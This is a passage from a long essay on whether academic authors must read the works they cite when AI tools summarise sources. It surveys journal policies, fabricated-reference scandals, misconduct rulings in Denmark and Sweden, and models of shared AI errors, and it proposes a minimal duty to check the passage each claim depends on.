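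Allhoff also asked whether an author could ask for summaries of the ten most important papers on a topic and then decide which ones to pursue. Douglas Portmore, the journal's editor in chief, saw no dishonesty in that. He said the policy doesn't forbid using ChatGPT to tidy a sentence, though he would want authors to disclose that an AI had written the code for their diagrams.

The journal is stricter with its reviewers, who must base their opinion solely on their own reading of the manuscript and not on an AI summary. The policy does not explicitly forbid authors from relying on a summary to describe an article they cite, and the journal's general requirement that authors take responsibility applies only if the description is wrong.

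The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) adopted its first AI policy in July 2026. According to Akira Kato's *Generating the New World* (2026), a critique on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, a submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' contribution must "clearly outweigh" the AI's. A paper fails if the AI did enough that a human who had done the same would deserve co-authorship.

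Kato doubts that anyone can apply this objectively. Legal scholars don't agree on when a research assistant should become a co-author, even when everyone involved is human. Even collecting literature requires judgement about what is relevant. An outsider to the research is badly placed to decide, and Kato fears that a vague test, combined with a disclosure duty and possibly severe sanctions, will put authors off useful tools. Niccolò Ridi, another writer on the blog, had already criticised the policy, mainly over enforcement.

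The test also has little to do with whether the citations are accurate. Suppose one author has an AI summarise 40 articles, reads none of them, and writes an original argument from the summaries, while another reads all 40 and has the AI draft most of the paper. The first would probably pass, because a human assistant who had only written summaries would normally get a line of thanks. The second would probably fail, despite being much less likely to misdescribe the sources. The ban on AI-written articles at *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has the same limitation.

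### Vouching for every claim

The clearest demand for checking comes from LessWrong, which is not a journal but a forum for long essays, many of them about AI. In late 2025, its policy allowed people to use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and were willing to "vouch for everything in the result". It barred them from including anything they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand.

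This rule applies to claims, so looking up the references isn't enough. A poster who writes that a trial found a 3-point fall in blood pressure has to verify that figure, not just that the link to the trial works. But the policy doesn't define verifying, so someone could argue that asking a second chatbot counts.

The moderators also gave a rough minimum of one minute of work for every 50 words, meant to cover several readings and substantial edits. At that rate, a 3,000-word essay would need an hour. If it cited 20 papers, spending the whole hour on them would allow only three minutes each and leave no time for editing, so a poster who worked only the minimum would not have time to read the sources.

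As an exception, the policy lets posters put unedited AI text in a labelled section that stays closed until a reader clicks on it. They don't have to worry about the quality of that text as long as the rest of the post makes sense without it. Anyone who quotes from such a section is quoting text that nobody has vouched for.

| Policy | Must authors disclose AI use? | What it asks about sources | Does it ask authors to read them? |
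|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics editors' joint statement | Yes | Nothing specific | No |
| *Ethics* | Yes, with the tool and how they used it | Answer for sources cited and omitted, and trace borrowed ideas | Not explicitly |
| EJIL's test of contribution | Yes, under a separate duty | Nothing specific | No |
| LessWrong | Only for text they post unedited | Include no claim they haven't verified | In effect, for any claim about a paper |

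### Screening and bans

Editors can check that a cited work exists by looking it up, but they can't see whether the author read it, so they have mostly enforced the rule against citing works that don't exist.

In January 2026, Fortune reported that ICLR, a large AI conference, had hired GPTZero to check submissions for fabricated citations during peer review. By long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation is in principle enough to reject a paper. NeurIPS still accepted papers containing them in 2025, since reviewers can't apply that norm if they don't look up the references.

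Screening for ghost references still needs people. In Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), a Dutch research group found legitimate explanations for the overwhelming majority of references its system couldn't retrieve. Some were older than the internet, some were translated, and others were to articles the citing author had marked as forthcoming.

The editors of *Ethics* reserve the right to bar people who break their policy from submitting or reviewing, which goes further than rejecting a single paper. In May 2026, Retraction Watch's weekly news list included the headline that researchers who use hallucinated references would face a ban from arXiv. The server has no peer reviewers who might catch a false reference, so the threat of a ban may be one of its few deterrents.

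A ban's fairness depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. A ban that also covered real works cited with garbled details would punish some authors who had read those works.

### Correcting the references and keeping the claims

After publication, a journal can correct or retract a paper. The *Lancet* audit found that publishers had taken no action on most of the papers it flagged.

A correction can also be inadequate if it only replaces fake references. Retraction Watch reported on an article whose fake references were discovered after a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital asked a librarian, Waite, for help finding them. The article's author, Atallah, supplied a new list of 25 sources, all of which appear to exist. She said the corrections changed only the references and that "all claims remain unchanged".

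That should worry a reader more than it reassures. References are supposed to show what a claim is based on, but here the author made the claims first and found papers to support them afterwards. If the claims were textbook facts, real papers supporting them would be easy to find and the article might now be sound. Otherwise, some of the wording would probably have needed to change once the author had read 25 different sources. An editor could have asked her for the passage that supports each claim.

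Waite said that fake references made a librarian's job "so much harder". Waite had expected to see them on the wider internet, but not in reputable scientific journals.

### The editors' own editorial

Editors are usually the ones who apply these rules, but some have published false references themselves. In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, published an editorial with their deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby, about threats to academic freedom and to research on social justice.

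According to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026), at least nine of the editorial's 31 references are to articles that don't exist or have the wrong journal or author names. Some credit real scholars with articles they didn't write, and others attach the wrong authors to real journals. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating in September.

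The errors look like the ones chatbots make, though careless copying can also produce a wrong journal or a wrong name. They would have been easy to find, since looking up five of the 31 references at random would have given about an 85% chance of hitting at least one of the nine faulty ones. The authors were the journal's most senior editors, so any check would have had to come from a junior colleague or the publisher. If the publisher screens every reference list automatically, junior colleagues don't have to check their seniors' work.

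### When a false reference is misconduct

Journals can withdraw a paper, but they can't discipline its author as an employer can. Universities and, in some countries, national boards decide whether someone has committed research misconduct, and they usually consider the author's state of mind as well as the error.

In May 2025, the Danish Board on Research Misconduct found misconduct in a case involving AI for the first time. It ruled against Hans Bonde, a sports historian who was then a professor at the University of Copenhagen, over a manuscript he had submitted to a journal. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* reports that the introduction contained ten fictitious passages and references generated by AI, including a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before it was published.

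The three kinds of misconduct in Danish law are fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. To find someone guilty of fabrication, the board must establish that the person made up data without disclosing it, that they did so intentionally or with gross negligence, and that the error was material to the research. Lesser cases go to the university's own committee.

Three months earlier, the same board had cleared researchers whose grant application contained fictitious AI-generated references. It accepted that the references were fabrication, but found neither intent nor gross negligence. The researchers hadn't written the sections containing the references, and they had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application. In Bonde's case, the board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and to his experience. The two decisions therefore depended less on the references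 than on what the board thought each researcher should have done about them.

*Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reports that Bonde acknowledges making mistakes. But he disputes the ruling, and his lawyer has asked the board to reopen the case. The request relies on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at Copenhagen, according to University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling*.

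Nielsen argues that "data" in the law generally means primary sources, not literature that an author cites as background. On that reading, citing an invented article in an introduction is not fabrication, however careless the author was. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, replies that the documents prepared for the law call for a broad reading of "data". The ordinary meaning favours Nielsen, since few people would call a reference list data. But if the documents are as clear as Riis reports, they are a strong reason to reject the narrow reading. The question matters well beyond Bonde's case because most fabricated references are to background literature.

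Riis rejects the excuse that others would easily spot an error as obvious as "John Doe". He compares a chatbot's reference to one from a colleague, which a researcher also has to trace to the original and check. Of these authorities, he comes closest to requiring authors to open the source. Denmark's code of conduct for research, updated in January 2026, isn't legally binding but asks for disclosure of AI use in line with recognised guidelines.

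Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct recently dismissed a case about *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports allegations that the book contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. The university received the allegations in an anonymous report on 6 July 2026 and referred the case to the board, following Swedish regulations. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

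By 21 September, the board had dropped the case, so Dignum has no misconduct finding against her. The dismissal does not mean that every reference in the book is correct, and she accepts that there were mistakes. Her explanation is plausible in general, since authors were getting references wrong long before chatbots.

A finding of misconduct can have serious consequences in Sweden. In a case that did not involve AI, the board ruled in April 2024 that a professor at Halmstad University had intentionally plagiarised a student report. The professor lost at all three levels of appeal. Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the vice-chancellor asked a government board to decide whether the plagiarism was grounds for dismissal.

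According to Research Professional News' *This week*, the Swedish board holds all of a paper's named authors responsible for misconduct by any of them. The Danish researchers who escaped a finding partly because others had written the faulty sections might have fared worse under that rule, although their case concerned an application, not a paper.

Misconduct boards will deal with only a tiny share of the problem. Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025) reports that the Swedish board received 32 suspected cases of all kinds of misconduct in 2024. The *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers alone.

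Some researchers would set a lower bar for misconduct. The AI Incident Database carries a report from *The Times* on a book in which at least 11 of the 21 citations in the first chapter matched no known academic paper, including one to a nonexistent "Harvard AI Journal". Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who analysed the chapter, called it "research misconduct". Naddaf and Quill describe how a dental journal cited one of Cabanac's own works under a title he couldn't recognise.

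Research integrity boards have tended to be more forgiving, even before AI. *Author of a non-fiction work did not violate responsible conduct of research*, from Finland's research integrity board TENK, describes a 2021 case in which a reader accused a peer-reviewed book's author of fabrication, partly over wrongly cited references. The university judged the inaccuracies insignificant. Cabanac's description fits what happened to the reference list, but a board would still have to ask how it happened and how much of the book depended on it.

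## Must authors read everything they cite?

Journals hold authors responsible for their references, but few explicitly require them to read the works they cite, and many authors don't. The study of copied misprints estimated that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) surveyed 94 researchers, and 13 of the 75 who used AI tools admitted citing AI-suggested papers they hadn't read. The true number is probably higher, since people tend to underreport habits they aren't proud of. Either many researchers are neglecting a duty, or they don't have to read everything they cite.

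### What a citation promises

Andrew Hufton, editor-in-chief of the journal *Patterns*, argues in *Cite what you read, read what you cite* (2025) that readers should be able to assume that authors have read the papers they cite. In one of his examples, which involves no AI, an author reads an early version of a paper online, then cites the later journal version out of courtesy without opening it. Researchers sometimes change their conclusions during peer review, so the author may be vouching for a claim that the researchers have since dropped.

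TsviBT (2025) argues more generally, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, that people who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and that listeners can question them and trace the claim back to whoever first made it. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve, Alice has only one accuser. Similarly, if three authors take their descriptions of a trial from the same summary, a reader who counts three independent readings is wrong.

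Citing an unread work can deceive readers because they still rely on citations. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 86 of the 94 researchers said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) mentions accounts of science in which authors cite works to persuade, or as shorthand for ideas whose source they never read. If all readers expected this, a citation would deceive nobody, like the box people tick to say they have read a website's terms and conditions.

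The bigger problem with the argument from promising is that it doesn't require authors to read what they cite. Hufton allows them to cite a work they haven't read if they say so in the text, so the argument only rules out pretending to have read it.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, makes a related argument about AI-written philosophy. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he considers a text's human authorship "evidence about evidence". Readers with little time can't judge every argument on its merits, so it helps them to know that an expert chose the words. Similarly, few readers will open 40 cited papers, but knowing that a specialist has read them is a reason to trust the descriptions.

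Dale Miller objected in the comments that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters. That may be true of a paper's main argument, but it is less true of its references, because 23 of the 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed said they don't check references thoroughly. If the author hasn't read the sources either, quite possibly nobody has.

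Schwitzgebel's argument depends on human experts being better than models, which several commenters doubted. If models came to describe papers more accurately than people do, knowing that a person had written a description would be a reason to trust it less.

### The researcher who gets misdescribed

A false account also harms the person whose work it describes. A summary on the publisher's page gave readers reason to dismiss Williams-Hoffman's study by reporting three measurements instead of 51.

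Authors can also credit the wrong person. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Radu and Rocher (2026) warn against citing famous names instead of the original source. This mistake shows a poor grasp of the field. They argue that it does the most harm to people whose work already gets too little credit, including women and beginners. They conclude that researchers who use LLM-generated text remain responsible for every claim and for attributing ideas to the people who had them.

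Reading the cited paper isn't enough to get credit right, though. An author can read a famous article carefully and never learn that someone else published the idea ten years earlier. 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) points out that academic credit goes to whoever published an idea first, not to the source where the author found it. An author may therefore owe a citation to a paper that didn't influence the work. A good search tool might help more in finding such a paper than rereading the famous article.

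An accurate description of a paper harms no one, even if the author took it from a summary. Authors owe the researchers they cite a correct description of their work, and reading is a means to that. But an author who skips the reading saves time while the cited researcher bears the risk of being misrepresented. This makes skipping it worse than an ordinary gamble, in which people risk only what is theirs.

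### How one formula lost its source

Misdescriptions spread when later authors copy them. *Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces how, for more than three decades, psychologists credited a popular formula to a book chapter that doesn't contain it.

In many timed experiments, researchers measure both how fast and how accurately people answer questions. People who hurry make more mistakes, so the inverse efficiency score combines the two measures by dividing the average response time by the proportion of correct answers. Someone who takes 500 milliseconds and gets 80% right scores 625, and so does someone who takes 600 milliseconds and gets 96% right. Lower scores are supposed to mean better performance.

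Papers commonly cite a 1978 chapter by James Townsend and Gregory Ashby for the score, and at least 19 did so in 2023, but the chapter contains neither the score's name nor its formula. The formula appears in the pair's 1983 book, where they used it to illustrate a theoretical point and called the measure of accuracy a compromise. In 1989, two other researchers described this as a suggestion to use the formula on data. John Christie, one of the three people who have now traced this history, named the score in a 1995 master's thesis. A paper he cowrote that year spread the belief that the score corrects for people trading accuracy for speed.

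Later authors added rules that Townsend and Ashby never stated and reversed one piece of their advice. Townsend and Ashby thought that researchers could often ignore errors when they were rare, so a score combining speed and accuracy would matter most when errors were common. An influential 2011 review recommended the score only when at least 90% of answers were correct. That review was mostly discouraging about the score, yet authors cite it in support of using it. In simulations, Liesefeld and Janczyk found that the score doesn't correct well for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and that another measure does better.

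Many of these authors would have seen the problem by opening the 1978 chapter and searching it for the formula. But reading wouldn't have prevented every mistake. The researchers who misdescribed the 1983 book in 1989 gave a page number and quoted from it, so they had evidently looked at it. One sentence in the book refers to "the ratio of the two" without making clear which two, and an anonymous reviewer of the 2026 article misread it too. Even Townsend, in a later commentary, credited the formula to his own 1978 chapter. The chapter and book are mathematically difficult, and someone without the training could misread them in good faith.

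Language models could make this kind of error more common by giving many authors the same mistake. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a simple mathematical model to show when that matters. In the model, many papers address a yes-or-no question. A share *s* of them adopt one AI's answer without independent work. The rest have careful authors, who each reach the right answer with probability *q* and whose mistakes are independent. A summary of the field then reports the majority view.

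If the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that got it right, which make up a share of (1 − *s*) × *q*. The majority is correct only if that share is more than half:

(1 − *s*) × *q* > 1/2, which means *s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If careful authors are right 80% of the time, most papers will be right as long as fewer than 37.5% copy the AI's wrong answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers copy it. Of the 700 careful papers, 560 are right, which is a majority of the 1,000. If 400 copy it, only 480 papers are right, and the summary repeats the AI's mistake. If authors who use the AI adopt its answer only half the time and otherwise work independently, most papers will be right as long as fewer than 75% of authors use it.

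Kuhle's careful authors do original research, but the same reasoning applies to an author who is only reading a cited paper. People who read a paper separately will tend to make different mistakes, while people who paste it into the same chatbot may make the same one. Using different chatbots may not help much. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

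The model leaves out much of real research, such as experts whose opinions outweigh the majority's. It also shows that the field can tolerate some copying, which weakens the model as an argument that every author must read every source. But an individual author can't know how many others are relying on the same summary.

### Answering for the claim

Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks it makes little difference who wrote a sentence. He argued about this with Basbøll, who teaches academic writing, on Basbøll's blog, Inframethodology. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a post there, gives Basbøll's account of the exchange. Kodsi sees academic writing as a way to circulate claims and arguments. "What matters is the research, not the researcher," he wrote, and he pointed out that assistants, editors and reviewers already shape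 published work.

Basbøll replied that good ideas circulate anyway, through talks, emails and working papers. In his view, academics publish mainly to expose their results to people who can find the mistakes, so the author must be someone who can take in a criticism and change course. He also thinks that writing out the reasons for a claim prepares a researcher to do this.

Basbøll may be wrong about what publication is mainly for, since many readers only want the result. His argument is stronger about what happens after someone finds a mistake. A reader who asks where the walking trial showed a lasting benefit needs an answer, and the author can't get one from a chatbot session that ended months ago. The misconduct cases show that an author who hasn't read the trial can still be held to account, but that author can't defend the claim or explain what else in the paper depends on it.

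Even people who care only about quality accept part of this. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, argue that philosophy journals should strongly consider publishing an excellent paper even if an AI wrote it. They imagine a man who writes a brilliant paper in his sleep, and they expect most people to agree that a journal should publish it. But they also want every AI paper to have a human sponsor who checks the citations and vouches for the work before submitting it.

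### What reading does for the author

Reading can also change the author's mind. In *AI As A Writing Tool*, Levy describes summarising literature he thought he knew and discovering connections or confusions he had missed, which sometimes led him to change his hypothesis. An author who hands the summarising to a model loses that chance, and a student who does so may never learn to find their way around a field.

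Levy adds that experienced scholars probably lose less by skipping this work. He also finds reviewing the same literature again tedious, and mainly wants to avoid assuming that the tedious part contributes nothing.

This is a good reason to read, but a weak basis for a duty to anyone else, because a researcher who learns less from a project mostly harms that project. Someone who wants new ideas might also get more from slowly reading two of the 40 papers chosen to fill out an introduction than from reading them all.

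### Research assistants, abstracts and very long reviews

Someone who rejects the duty can point to how scholars already work. A professor asks a graduate assistant to summarise 20 papers, cites several of them from the assistant's notes, and thanks the assistant in the acknowledgements. Hardly anyone calls this misconduct. If it's acceptable, the objector can argue, then so is relying on a model that has processed the full text of the same papers.

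Unlike a language model, a research assistant has a reputation to lose, can return to the paper when a question comes up, and will usually admit to not having understood the statistics. Assistants also learn from the job. In the comments on the philosopher Dan Kaufman's post *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Michel Xhignesse pointed out that academics give assistants this work partly to train them. Basbøll adds that blaming assistants is common in research scandals, so relying on them was never as safe as Kodsi implies.

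These replies don't fully answer the objection. Training research assistants benefits them but doesn't make the citation more accurate. A model with the paper's full text can also answer follow-up questions and point to a passage. The remaining differences are how often assistants and models make mistakes and who is accountable for them, and the error rate could change with the next model. It's more consistent to apply one standard to both. If Hufton is right, a professor who cites a paper from an assistant's notes without saying so also misleads readers, even though this custom is older than chatbots.

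Authors have also long relied on abstracts and review articles. Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers shouldn't cite a paper without reading at least its abstract or a direct summary from the source. That would stop people citing papers that don't exist, but an abstract can omit the caution in the discussion section, as Thelwall's results suggest. An author who relies on a review article can simply cite the review. Liesefeld and colleagues recommend writing "as cited in" when an author knows a work only through another one, and they want journals to state that this is acceptable if done sparingly. Many researchers seem to fear that it looks lazy.

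If a review covers 400 papers and each takes an hour, one person needs ten full working weeks to read them. Teams usually divide the work, and some now give part of it to software. Hufton says they should describe their method so that others can repeat it. A team could report, for example, that a model extracted the sample sizes and that two people checked a random 50 of them. Readers then know how the team read the papers to get those numbers.

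That works for a table of sample sizes, but less well for a sentence in the conclusion that cites one of the 400 papers, because few readers will check the methods section to see whether anyone on the team opened the paper.

### What if the model is better at it?

Matthew Braham, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument, compared his marking of 49 short exam answers with Claude's and decided Claude had done better. He had tired quickly, been lenient with neat handwriting and marked more harshly at some times than at others. He asked why anyone would prefer human error to accuracy from a machine.

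Marking 30-word answers against a lecture script is easier than describing a paper, and Braham was the only judge. In the same discussion, a commenter, Michel, described asking Claude to locate two lines from a famous epic poem. Claude named the wrong works, then invented book and line numbers after Michel supplied the right work. Neither story is strong evidence of how often models err, but Michel's request is closer to what an author asks for when looking for a citation.

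Still, people misdescribe papers often enough for Braham's question to be serious. Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8% of medical quotations from before AI. Liesefeld and colleagues cite a study in psychology in which 9.5% of 3,347 citing claims completely mischaracterised earlier research. Both rates include authors who never opened the source, so they don't show how often careful readers make mistakes. But if a tired author who read a paper misdescribed it 8% of the time and a good model did so 4% of the time, the author would publish twice as many errors by working without the model.

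An author can do better than either by comparing the model's description with the paper. If the author catches half the model's mistakes and adds none, the error rate falls to 2%. So a better model is a reason to change how authors work, but not to stop looking at the source. However, people may not catch half the mistakes. Schwitzgebel warns that there is a great difference between writing something and "nodding along while reading" it, and a fluent description may lead the author to see what it describes. That is a reason to find the passage before reading the model's account.

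If models eventually made almost no mistakes of this kind, a check by the author would add very little. Nobody has shown that models are that accurate, and those in Zyskind's test still overstated what papers had covered. But anyone defending the duty to read has to accept that the argument from accuracy gets weaker as models improve, while the arguments from honesty and from answering for the claim don't.

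### Does only the truth matter?

A more radical objection is that nobody should care how an author arrived at a true statement. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes and argues against the view that a sound argument is sound whether it came from solitary thought, a conversation or a chatbot, so people should judge only the result. Loi replies that philosophers have no shared standard for judging results alone, because they disagree about what ethics is for and whether the thinker's own engagement is part of doing it.

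That reply doesn't help with citations, because they have a shared standard, which is whether the source supports the sentence. The objection is therefore stronger here than in ethics and needs a different answer.

Part of the answer is that an author who cites a source for a statement claims both that the statement is true and that the source supports it. Walking may well lower blood pressure, but an author who cites the invented 12-week trial as evidence for this has still misdescribed the trial.

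The other part is that if the author doesn't check a claim, each reader has to. Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be worth reading if an AI had found it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Claude had helped to find. Mathematicians can rely on it because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No comparable program exists for the sentence "this trial found a lasting benefit", so a person has to check it. If that takes ten minutes and 200 readers depend on the claim, the author can spend ten minutes or the readers can spend 33 hours between them. In practice, most readers will trust the author, so probably nobody will check.

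This answer would be wrong if everyone had free, reliable software that compared each citing sentence with its source. Authors would then have no more reason to make the comparison by hand than to check a calculator's long division.

### Facts from a model and facts from a newspaper

Someone on an internet forum raised a narrower version of the objection while defending a post against critics. The post's facts came mostly from research by an LLM, and the defender didn't know how many of them anyone had checked against primary sources. The defender saw no difference in kind between this and a post that drew its facts from *The New York Times*, and thought that models might invent more but journalists are more likely to mislead with statements that are technically true.

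A critic replied that newspapers have standards for checking facts and dismiss reporters who make things up. Readers also know roughly how news stories go wrong, such as by leaving out an inconvenient fact, and can allow for it, but they know much less about how a model's answers go wrong. In a separate exchange, another forum user described treating a model as a slightly less reliable colleague, and said it would be silly to check everything a colleague says. Someone answered that a colleague with no special knowledge of crop rotation will generally say so, while a model often produces a confident summary anyway.

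Both sides were arguing about reliability, which depends on the model, the newspaper and the subject. For everyday learning, the defender has a good case, because people learn most of what they know from imperfect sources without tracing it back.

But the comparison with a newspaper fails when it comes to citation. A writer who learned about a trial from *The New York Times* can cite *The New York Times*, so readers know the writer relied on a reporter and can look up the story. A writer who learned about the trial from a chatbot and cites the trial hides their reliance on the chatbot. This is like reading the news story and then citing the scientific paper, which was bad practice long before AI.

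Citing a chatbot's summary of a trial isn't much use. Another reader who asks the same question may get a different answer, and a saved transcript shows only what the model wrote, not whether the trial supports it. A writer who learned of the trial from a newspaper can cite the article, but one who admits relying on a chatbot has no independent, checkable account to send readers to. The easiest solution is usually to read the trial report.

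### Four citations and how much to read

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) lists several reasons authors cite, including using someone's technique or data, comparing results, and giving credit or background. How much of a source an author needs to read depends on what the citing sentence tells readers about it.

**Credit for an idea.** Kuhle credits the 18th-century French thinker Condorcet with the principle that a majority of independent judges will usually be right if each is right more often than not. An author who wants to credit the same principle needs to know that it appears in Condorcet's 1785 book and that he has a good claim to have published it first. Reading the whole book would be a slow way to check the first point and wouldn't establish the second. The author could find the passage, or rely on a historian and write "as cited in", but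 it would be a mistake to add a detail about Condorcet's reasoning found only in a summary.

An introduction might contain the background sentence "Researchers have tested walking as a treatment for mildly raised blood pressure", with a reference to the 12-week trial. The abstract would be enough to support that sentence, along with a quick check that the journal hasn't retracted the paper, because the sentence describes only what the researchers did. If the author changes "have tested" to "have shown the value of", the abstract may no longer be enough, because the sentence now depends on the result.

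An author who cites a source for a method should usually read the passage that defines the method and find out whether anyone has shown that it works. Suppose a psychologist writes "We combined speed and accuracy using the inverse efficiency score" and cites the 1978 chapter. Looking for the formula there would have shown the psychologist that the chapter was the wrong source and prompted a search for a better one. Liesefeld and colleagues make an exception for methods such as the *t* test, a standard way to compare two averages, and don't expect researchers to read the original paper before using it. They admit that nobody has settled where to draw the line, and warn that textbook knowledge contains serious mistakes too. They put the heaviest responsibility on the first people to adopt a new method, which seems right, since later users will copy them.

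Authors need to read the whole of any paper that their argument depends on. Suppose a health economist argues that surgeries should prescribe walking because it will save money on blood-pressure drugs over ten years, and cites the 12-week trial for the benefit. The researchers report the 3-point fall in the abstract, but only in the discussion do they say that nobody measured blood pressure after week 12. The ten-year saving depends on what happens after that, so relying on a summary could ruin the economist's argument as well as misdescribe the trial. Authors also need to read the whole of any paper they criticise, because a critic who has read only a summary may attack a claim that the researchers never made.

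In Kuhle's model, a paper is worth verifying when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the damage if it is, exceeds the effort of checking. This helps to explain why these cases differ. If a description has a 5% chance of being wrong and the mistake would waste an hour of someone's time, the expected loss is three minutes, which doesn't justify a long check. If the mistake would waste 100 hours, the expected loss is five hours, and reading the paper is worth the time. Authors who apply this rule selfishly will check too little, because they do the checking while other people suffer most of the damage, so it makes sense to call checking a duty and not just good advice.

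### The least that authors owe

A rule that authors must read every cited work from beginning to end fails. It would condemn harmless references to Condorcet and make large reviews nearly impossible, and it still wouldn't guarantee an accurate description. A much weaker rule survives the objections:

For each statement about a source, an author must either read the part of the source that the statement depends on, including any limits the researchers stated, or point readers to the account the author relied on.

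The second option covers the author who relies on a review article, the professor who works from an assistant's notes, and the team that publishes the data its software extracted. A good model may find the passage and draft the sentence, but the author still has to look at the passage, however accurate the model is on average, because the reader will assume that someone did.

An author could try to use the second option for everything by disclosing that a chatbot had summarised all the sources. That would be honest, but readers would have no reason to accept the claims, since they could check the chatbot's account only by reading the papers themselves. If a critic challenged a result the argument depends on, the author would also be unable to respond.

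Following the rule takes less time than it may seem. An author might cite 40 papers, five for results that the argument depends on, five for methods, and 30 for background or credit. At two hours for each results paper, one hour for each methods paper and ten minutes for each of the rest, the reading would take 20 hours. Reading all 40 papers at two hours each would take 80.
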